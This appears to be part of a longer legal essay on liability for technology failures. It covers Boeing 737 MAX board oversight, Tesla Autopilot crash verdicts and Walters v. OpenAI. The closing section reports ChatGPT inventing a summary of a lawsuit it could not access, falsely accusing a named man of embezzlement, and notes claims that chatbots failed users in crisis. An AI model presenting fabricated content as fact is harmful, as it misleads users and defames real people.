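The MAX was an older 737 design with larger engines, whose position on the wings tended to tilt the nose up. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS originally acted only if the plane met the air at a steep angle and was under a high G-force, but in 2016 Boeing changed it so that a steep angle was enough. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor on the outside of the plane. If ice or a bird damaged the sensor, MCAS could push down the nose of a plane that was flying level, and do so again each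 time the pilots pulled up.

Different people at Boeing knew about parts of this problem before the first crash. In 2013 engineers proposed a check that would have detected a false reading, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing's analysts found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. They assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, so they rated a dangerous outcome as extremely unlikely. Boeing never updated the safety assessment it had sent the FAA in 2014, and the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. In August 2017 the company learned that a cockpit alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the planes. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

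### The forecast of 15 crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order giving crews a procedure for unwanted nose-down movements. The agency finished its risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The analysts predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 planes if nobody fixed the flaw. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the new procedure and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

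The forecast was very sensitive to that last assumption. If ten crews in 100 failed to react in time, the same method would predict about 150 crashes, other things being equal. There was already some reason to doubt that only one crew in 100 would fail. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault on the same plane and recovered with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. At a failure rate of one in 100, the chance of at least one crash in two such incidents is about 2%. The FAA could reply that neither crew had seen the new procedure, but the crew in the second crash followed Boeing's emergency procedures, according to Zurn, and still could not regain control.

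The FAA projected fifteen crashes over several decades, and estimated that the planes already in service would have one fatal crash every two to three years. At that rate, there was an 8% to 12% chance of another crash in the 97 days after the analysts finished. On the last of those days, 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

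FAA leaders had weighed the forecast along with pilots' reaction times and the time needed for a redesign, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Aerospace America reports that the agency thought its emergency order was sufficient. Boeing's staff reached a similar conclusion in their own risk assessment. The public learned of the FAA's forecast only at a congressional hearing in December 2019, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Zurn describes messages from Boeing's chief executive to its board, none of which mentions a crash forecast.

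### The duty to set up a reporting system

Boeing, as a company, has had to answer to the families. In August 2026 it admitted in open court that it was fully responsible for the Ethiopian crash, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026). Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that an Illinois jury awarded one victim's family $29 million.

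Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, not to the people its products harm. If they breach it, the company can recover its losses from them. Directors rarely sue themselves, so stockholders may bring the claim in the company's name if they can show that the board cannot consider it impartially.

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that news of such problems reaches them. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

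In both cases, the claimant must prove bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is gross negligence, which Delaware company law treats as close to recklessness, because a director can recklessly ignore a risk without knowingly neglecting the duty to oversee it. The distinction matters because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

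Few claims that directors had failed to monitor their company survived a motion to dismiss until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries. The board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and allowed the claim to proceed. The company's nominal compliance with food safety regulations did not defeat the claim, because such rules don't usually tell the board what to monitor.

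Zurn found the allegations against Boeing's directors remarkably similar to those in Marchand v. Barnhill. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that employees' concerns went to a Safety Review Board of middle managers, which had no link to the directors. According to the complaint, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week after the Lion Air crash before writing to the directors, and then told them the MAX was safe. Attendance at their first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation of their own.

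Boeing's lawyers argued that the board had overseen safety by following the FAA's certification of the plane. The judge replied, as the court had in *Marchand*, that satisfying a regulator does not show that directors monitored safety themselves. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, gives another reason to reject the argument. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, yet the plane crashed twice in five months.

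The stockholders could therefore pursue both kinds of oversight claim, citing the first crash as the warning the board had ignored. The directors settled before trial, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to have a board committee on aerospace safety, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chair and chief executive.

### When reports protect directors

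In January 2024, with the new system in place, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair nearby rivets and did not put the bolts back or record the removal. Stockholders sued again, citing dozens of reports in which the directors had read about inexperienced staff, defective parts and poor record-keeping.

The same judge dismissed that suit in August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn 2026). She held that a report is a "red flag" only if it clearly warns of illegality or serious harm to the company. The directors must also have ignored it in bad faith, and it must concern a problem similar to the one that caused the harm. The reports in this case mostly described general risks that managers were trying to reduce. One risk, workers wrongly certifying that they had finished a step, had not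 improved in three years. Zurn thought the managers' continuing efforts showed that the system was working, though a stricter judge might have expected the board to intervene.

This gives directors a reason to ask for information, unlike the rules that can leave an agency better off if it never tests its model. But it also lets a board protect itself by collecting reports and accepting management's plans, even if the plans don't work. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* interprets the ruling as limiting oversight claims against directors. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, describes one that still survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025.

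Under the 2026 ruling, an annual slide showing that a model wrongly flags 5% of people would probably count as evidence of a general risk. The crash forecast, by contrast, concerned one identified flaw that had already contributed to 189 deaths, and it estimated how many more crashes would follow. Directors who had read it and done nothing would have struggled to claim that they had seen no red flag.

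### Officers who had the power to prevent an offence

Under the responsible corporate officer rule, an executive can be guilty of a crime without knowing about it. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 by five votes to four. It reasoned that the food and drug law protects consumers who cannot check products for themselves and covers anyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment. Justice Frank Murphy, who later dissented in *Yamashita*, also dissented here, writing that guilt is personal.

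*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and Park argued that he had left sanitation to reliable subordinates. The prosecution had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. He could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless. Prosecutors weakened his claim that he had relied on his staff by producing an earlier letter from the regulator about similar conditions in Philadelphia. A recorded problem can be important evidence even when the law doesn't require knowledge.

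Park's fine was only $250. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

Prosecutors charged conspiracy to defraud the United States, which requires intent, so the rule would not have helped them against Boeing's leaders. The rule applies mainly to laws that protect public health and make a violation a crime regardless of intent. It could reach an executive at a company that sells a diagnostic model, because the federal food and drug law also covers medical devices, including some software.

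### Adding together what employees knew

At Boeing, one employee might have known that MCAS depended on one sensor, another that slow pilot reactions could be catastrophic, and a third that the alert didn't work. Whether the company knew all three facts depends on the collective knowledge rule.

The leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), concerned a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report withdrawals above that amount but did not. The appeals court approved an instruction telling jurors to treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by dividing information among its staff. The offence also had to be wilful, and the court found evidence of wilfulness partly in the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties.

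Other courts have been more cautious. In a 2010 fraud case against the contractor SAIC, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty state of mind. In securities fraud cases, the Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Texas, considers the state of mind of the individuals who made or approved a statement. These limits make sense for fraud, because three employees who each know one harmless fact have not decided to deceive anyone. The case for adding facts together is stronger when a company has a duty to report or act on them.

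Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS, so they did not need the rule in their case against the company. In January 2021 Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

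The department signed a new agreement in May 2025 and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) values the agreement at $1.1 billion, including fines, compensation for families and spending on safety. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor granted the request in November 2025, saying he could not refuse it just because he disagreed about the public interest, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

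In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenges in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that the 2021 agreement no longer bound anyone and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called an earlier challenge premature in 2023. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026), so the prosecution ended without a conviction.

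### How command responsibility compares

| Rule | Who may be liable | Required knowledge | Required wrong or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | From "should have known" to conscious disregard, depending on the court and the superior | A subordinate's crime |
| Duty of oversight | Directors and officers, to their company | They knew they were failing in their duty | A loss to the company |
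| Responsible corporate officer | An officer with power to prevent or correct the violation | None | A violation of certain public welfare laws |
| Collective knowledge | The company | Its employees together knew the relevant facts | The company's own offence |

The duty of oversight is closest to the civilian form of command responsibility, which requires a superior to have consciously disregarded clear information. It goes further in one respect, because directors can be liable if they knowingly make no attempt to create a monitoring system, whereas the judges in *Čelebići* refused to convict commanders merely for lacking one. Courts treat flawed efforts in much the same way under both rules. The ICC appeal judges would not infer bad faith from the weakness of Bemba's inquiries, and the Delaware court would not infer it from Boeing's unsuccessful plans.

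The responsible corporate officer rule fits a faulty model better than command responsibility does, because it doesn't require a subordinate's crime. Under the food and drug law, the unlawful shipment is itself the violation, even if no one intended any harm. As a result, a conscientious executive may acquire a criminal record. A legislature that extended the rule to other models would need to define the violation precisely, because every model makes some errors and no executive could prevent them all.

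The collective knowledge rule applies only to organisations, so it would not help a prosecutor convict an individual Boeing director, or a commander over Minab.

### News of model failures and the board

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe this duty of oversight. A court could easily find that the safety of a company's main model is mission critical. The directors' best reply would be that no regulation covered the error. Delaware judges distinguish breaches of law from business risk, and have never held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. That defence would be weaker for a model used in medicine or aviation, where safety rules already exist.

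Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, set up a process for escalating them, and keep a record of what directors did. An AI company could make a board committee responsible, in writing, for model failures and set fixed dates for discussing them. The company would also have to decide which failures managers must report, since Boeing's directors heard only what Muilenburg chose to tell them. It might require managers to report any death linked to the model, any internal forecast of serious harm, and any error rate that doubles after release. Under its reformed system, Boeing aims to tell directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

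Employees also need a way to reach directors without going through their managers. An internal panel such as UnitedHealth's AI Review Board would do little to help with this if its findings reached only executives, as happened with Boeing's Safety Review Board.

A report to the board should include the assumptions behind its figures. A director without engineering training can still ask who tested the claim that 99 crews in 100 would react in time, or what the forecast would be if the true number were 90. If the board keeps a model in use while engineers fix it, the minutes should record how much harm the directors expected in the meantime and why they accepted it. Omitting this can hurt the directors in court, though they may worry that recording it would help a claimant. Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,000 documents before they sued, and Zurn was willing to infer that any information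 helpful to the directors but missing from those documents did not exist.

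## Tesla Autopilot and foreseeable misuse

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, depended on drivers watching the road while the car steered itself, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash that happened when a driver looked away. It awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. Six months earlier, a Florida appeals court had refused to let a family seek punitive damages from Tesla over a similar crash.

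Both cases concern foreseeable misuse, meaning use that a manufacturer did not intend but should have expected.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on and would have kept the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

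Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to trial. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. The parties disputed whether McGee had switched off automatic braking by pressing the accelerator.

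McGee told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign. He agreed he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes.

### What Tesla knew before the crash

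After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not reply. It later pointed out that the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had rejected the recommendations, but the letter it cited dates from June 2020, more than a year after the crash in Key Largo.

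Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where there might be pedestrians. Card Sound Road had pedestrians, sharp curves and cross traffic, yet Tesla let drivers turn the function on there. The car could detect what kind of road it was on and already used this information to limit its speed. Tesla also blocked the steering function if the driver's seat belt was unfastened or a door was open. General Motors had gone further with its Super Cruise system, which did not work outside the conditions it was designed for.

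Tesla also had records of McGee's own driving. If a driver ignored three warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often reset the system by pulling over, putting the car in park and then shifting back into drive. On average he had Autopilot running again within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

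The NTSB's recommendations gave Tesla notice of a general danger, and the logs recorded McGee's misuse. The logs don't prove that anyone at Tesla had looked at his record before the crash, but Tesla could easily have used such data to count how many customers were evading strikeouts.

NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. These findings support the claim that the design was defective, but they came too late to show what Tesla knew in 2019.

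### When a driver's fault breaks the chain

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that he might have reached for his phone even if he hadn't been using Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, but it did not have to be the main one. One of their experts, the engineer Alan Moore, proposed that Tesla should have locked drivers out of Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. Tesla objected that McGee would then have had fewer strikeouts, so nobody could know if he would have been locked out that day. Bloom thought this objection affected how much weight Moore's opinion deserved, because either the threat of a longer ban would have made McGee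 more careful or he would probably have been locked out. If McGee had behaved exactly as he did, the strikeout earlier in the drive would have disabled Autopilot under Moore's proposal before he reached the junction.

It is still unclear whether he would have watched the road while steering by himself. Moore's supporting "study" consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which is weak evidence. But Tesla has since introduced a week-long suspension, so it can't easily argue that the measure has no effect on drivers.

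The jury considered two strict product liability claims, defective design and failure to warn, so the plaintiffs didn't have to prove carelessness. In Florida, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. A manufacturer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that a customer misused the product. The user's conduct breaks the chain of causation if it was so extraordinary that no reasonable manufacturer would have planned for it, such as deliberately using the car to run someone over. Reaching for a phone is ordinary carelessness, and Autopilot monitored drivers because Tesla expected some of them to stop paying attention.

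A user's fault can also defeat a claim if it means the missing safeguard would have made no difference. In failure-to-warn cases, a user who never read the existing warnings normally can't complain that they were inadequate. McGee hadn't read the manual, but it was available only electronically, and an expert testified that drivers found it hard to reach on the car's touchscreen. Bloom left the jury to decide whether Tesla was to blame for his not reading it. The dashboard messages didn't resolve the issue in Tesla's favour either, because they told drivers to pay attention without mentioning that they might otherwise kill someone.

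Who was hurt may also matter to a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, had not chosen to use Autopilot or accepted any warnings about it.

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. If McGee had been the injured person and had sued over a crash that happened after Florida changed its law in March 2023, his 67% share of the fault would have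 barred him from recovering anything.

### What a safeguard is worth

In a negligence case, the plaintiffs would have had to show that a reasonable company would have added the lockout or restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The best-known framing of that question comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the 1932 tugboat case about industry custom, compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). The owner was negligent if *B* was less than *P* × *L*. Hand thought it fair to expect the owner to keep someone on board during working hours.

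Suppose a $50 safeguard would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk that a car will cause a $10 million loss. Removing that risk is worth $100, so the manufacturer should install the safeguard. In a million cars, it would cost $50 million and prevent about ten accidents, avoiding $100 million in losses. If the risk were below 1 in 200,000, the safeguard would cost more than it saved.

The probability of harm has to include foreseeable misuse. For example, one driver in 100 might habitually stop watching the road while the car steers, and one in 1,000 of those drivers might eventually cause a fatal crash. Multiplied together, these figures give the risk of 1 in 100,000. A company that assumes every driver obeys the manual treats the first figure as zero, which makes the safeguard look worthless. That assumption is plainly wrong once a single customer has had 23 strikeouts.

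The burden includes lost convenience as well as the price of parts. A lockout is cheap to program, but it takes away a feature drivers paid for. If they valued that convenience at $80 a car, the total burden would be $130 and the formula would no longer require the safeguard. The formula weighs convenience and risk in the same dollars, but many people would object to this result because drivers get the convenience and pedestrians bear much of the risk. American judges seldom give juries the formula and usually tell them only to decide what a reasonable person would have done.

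### The defence that the system is safer than people

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Tesla also published a safety report that purported to show far fewer accidents with Autopilot on than off. A manufacturer might use such figures to argue that selling the system can't be negligent, because more people would die without it.

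An average like this can be misleading, because drivers may use the system mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. The table uses invented crash rates per million miles and assumes that 90% of miles driven with the system are on highways, compared with 30% of miles driven without it.

| | Highways | Other roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
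| Human driver alone | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The system crashes 25% more often on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is less than half the human one.

Even a fair comparison with human drivers would not settle whether the manufacturer is liable. Suppose that a system prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 20, and that a cheap safeguard would prevent 15 of those 20. Without the safeguard, the system still saves 80 lives a year on balance, so the public is better off than if the manufacturer had sold nothing. But the safeguard would raise that number to 95, and the lives already saved do not justify leaving it out. Courts likewise hold a surgeon liable for carelessly leaving a swab inside a patient, even if the surgeon has the best record in the hospital. The same objection applies to Heller's comparison between machines and soldiers.

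The defence is stronger when the safeguard would stop people from using the system. If locking drivers out prevented 15 deaths caused by Autopilot but led to 20 deaths from ordinary human error, the lockout would increase total deaths by five. To make this argument in *Benavides*, Tesla would have needed evidence that Autopilot was safer than a human driver on roads like Card Sound Road, where Tesla's own manual instructed people not to use the steering function.

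Heavy liability could also keep a useful product off the market, because a manufacturer pays damages for the deaths its system causes but earns nothing directly for those it prevents. NetChoice, a technology trade association, joined a brief arguing that the award against Tesla would discourage innovation and make consumers less safe in the long term. This concern is reasonable, and it supports limiting liability to failures that a feasible safeguard or a better warning would have prevented.

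Florida is somewhat less strict. Claimants may propose a safer alternative design, but since a 2015 state Supreme Court ruling they can also win by showing that the product was less safe than consumers expected. Under that test, they can use a company's safety claims against it, because those claims raise expectations. Bloom relied on Musk's claim when she ruled that the danger of trusting Autopilot to avoid a collision might not be obvious to an ordinary buyer. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany also found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

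### Punishing a company for a risk it knew about

Punitive damages require worse conduct than selling a defective product. The classic American example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burning Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank was weak, and its engineers knew of fixes that would have cost a few dollars a car, and of a more thorough one that would have cost about $15. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award because the evidence suggested that Ford's managers had put off the fixes after weighing people's lives against profits.

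The company in *Grimshaw* was punished for the kind of calculation that Hand recommended, but the fixes were cheap enough that his formula would probably have required them. Punitive damages also deter a company that has already budgeted for compensation and would otherwise carry on as before.

The result of such a calculation depends heavily on the value the company puts on a life. Ford staff did one for fuel leaks in rollovers, in a well-known memo that the *Grimshaw* jury did not see. They valued each death at $200,000 and estimated that an $11-per-vehicle fix across the industry would cost $137 million and bring $49.5 million in benefits. If they had valued each death at more than about $690,000, the estimated benefits would have exceeded the cost.

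Florida is much less willing than California to allow punitive damages. In 1986 its Supreme Court rejected a $3 million punitive award against Chrysler, although a woman had died when a car's fuel tank exploded after a rear-end collision, much as in *Grimshaw*. The court required a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Faegre Drinker's *Florida Courts of Appeal Scrutinizing Punitive Damages Claims* (2025) warns that claimants must do more than repeat their ordinary liability case and add that the company knew the product was unsafe.

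### Why Banner and Benavides came out differently

Jeremy Banner turned on Autopilot in his Tesla Model 3 about ten seconds before he hit a lorry crossing the road in front of him. He had set the speed to 69 miles an hour, 14 above the limit, and the car detected no steering or pedal input from him for the last eight seconds. The car did not brake, and it went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed him.

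A trial judge allowed Banner's estate to seek punitive damages, but the appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote that the evidence did not show that Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that its system was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". The system was state of the art, complied with industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. The estate also could not blame Tesla for leaving out technology that the company had never advertised and nobody had yet developed.

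Tesla argued that this ruling also barred punitive damages in *Benavides*. Bloom disagreed. The appeals court had decided whether the estate could add a claim for punitive damages to its complaint, whereas she had a fuller record of evidence. That record also showed that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done so too.

Her point about knowledge is not very convincing, because Banner's estate had also relied on the NTSB's warnings and on eight earlier crashes. Her point about what Tesla could have done is stronger. The appeals court was thinking mainly of a car that could recognise crossing traffic and stop, which may well have been impossible at the time. In *Benavides*, Tesla's expert tested three other 2019 cars at night to support the same argument about automatic braking. But a car doesn't need to recognise a parked Tahoe to block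 Autopilot on an unsuitable road.

The trial judge in *Banner* had also criticised Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. Kuntz did not explain why Tesla could not have done this. The two rulings therefore differ partly because of the evidence and partly because the judges defined the missing safeguard differently.

They may also have understood "likely" differently. A death that is very unlikely on any one trip can be almost certain over a billion trips. The Florida standard refers to a course of conduct, which suggests counting all the trips together, but on that view almost any carmaker could expect its products to kill someone. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had a stronger argument because they could also point to a specific warning and a remedy that Tesla had the technology to apply. Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find that the company had recklessly disregarded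 human life to develop its product and increase its profits.

### The appeal

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, it asked Bloom to overturn the award or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

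In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. That argument is weak on its own, because Tesla's 33% share of the fault is relative to McGee's, and a company can be reckless even if someone else was more to blame. The brief that NetChoice joined argues more persuasively that the jury judged a 2019 car by more recent standards. But the restriction on Super Cruise already existed in 2019, although Tesla maintains that hands-free systems like it need stricter safeguards than Autopilot did.

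Florida's attorney general, along with those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if calculated from Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or $387 million if calculated from the full $129 million, so only the first calculation would reduce the award.

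The appeal judges also have to decide how much weight to give *Banner*. A federal court that applies state law usually follows the state's intermediate appeals courts, unless it has good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. If the judges think *Banner* covers a failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, Tesla could avoid paying the $200 million and still owe the $42.6 million in compensation.

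## Chatbots that state falsehoods or fail users in crisis

The Miami verdict went against Tesla despite its warnings to drivers. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI's warnings to users had helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. The plaintiff argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that ChatGPT invented facts, and the judge disagreed. Dozens of plaintiffs now blame ChatGPT for suicides and mental breakdowns, and say OpenAI knew that its model could fail people in crisis.

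### Why knowing that a model errs was not enough

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the group's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT responded that it could not open links, but after several more tries it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. The real lawsuit did not mention Walters or embezzlement. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

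Walters sued, and his complaint cited public remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as evidence that the company knew about such inventions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, as Ballard Spahr (2024) reported. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI for three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim.

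Cason held that nobody in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it gets facts wrong. Riehl also knew this from experience. Walters had never agreed to any disclaimer, but that didn't help him, because a statement is defamatory only if its reader could reasonably believe it.

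Cason also found no negligence. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher would have done to prevent the error, but he offered no evidence of it. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued instead that releasing ChatGPT was itself careless. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's answer that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise a developer would be liable for every false output however much care it took, which would be strict liability.

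Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement about him was false or was aware that it was probably false. Suppose a chatbot makes a million statements a day about named people, and 1% are false. Its developer knows that about 10,000 false statements go out every day, but can't identify any of them, and each statement is 99% likely to be true. Cason's last reason was that Walters admitted the summary had done him no harm.

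Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit hopeless, still sees a problem with relying on industry practice, because OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard a court would judge it by. The 1932 tugboat case supports this concern, since a whole industry can be careless. AEI (2025) defends the ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors. But a warning is much cheaper than a better model, and a company that can win in court with warnings alone has less reason to pay for improvements.

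Walters might have had a stronger case if he had relied on a narrower documented error. ChatGPT could not open links, so it could only invent a summary of a linked document unless Riehl pasted in the text. The error rate for such requests was close to 100%, so a developer who knew this would know that any given answer was very likely invented. Continuing to refuse these requests was an obvious precaution. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that a technology law clinic at New York University suggested a similar approach to the court, which was to ask whether a safer design was available. This would avoid both automatic liability and complete immunity.

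### When someone relies on the answer

*Walters* was an easy case for OpenAI, since the only reader disbelieved the falsehood. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects harder cases in which people rely on the output or spread it. She also doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight as people trust chatbots more. A claimant in England would face a further obstacle, because the law there requires serious harm to reputation and each output may reach only one user.

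A suit against Google fits her description better. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says Google's AI-written search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Google moved the case to federal court, and Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. If customers did cancel, Google can't argue, as OpenAI did, that nobody believed the output or lost anything.

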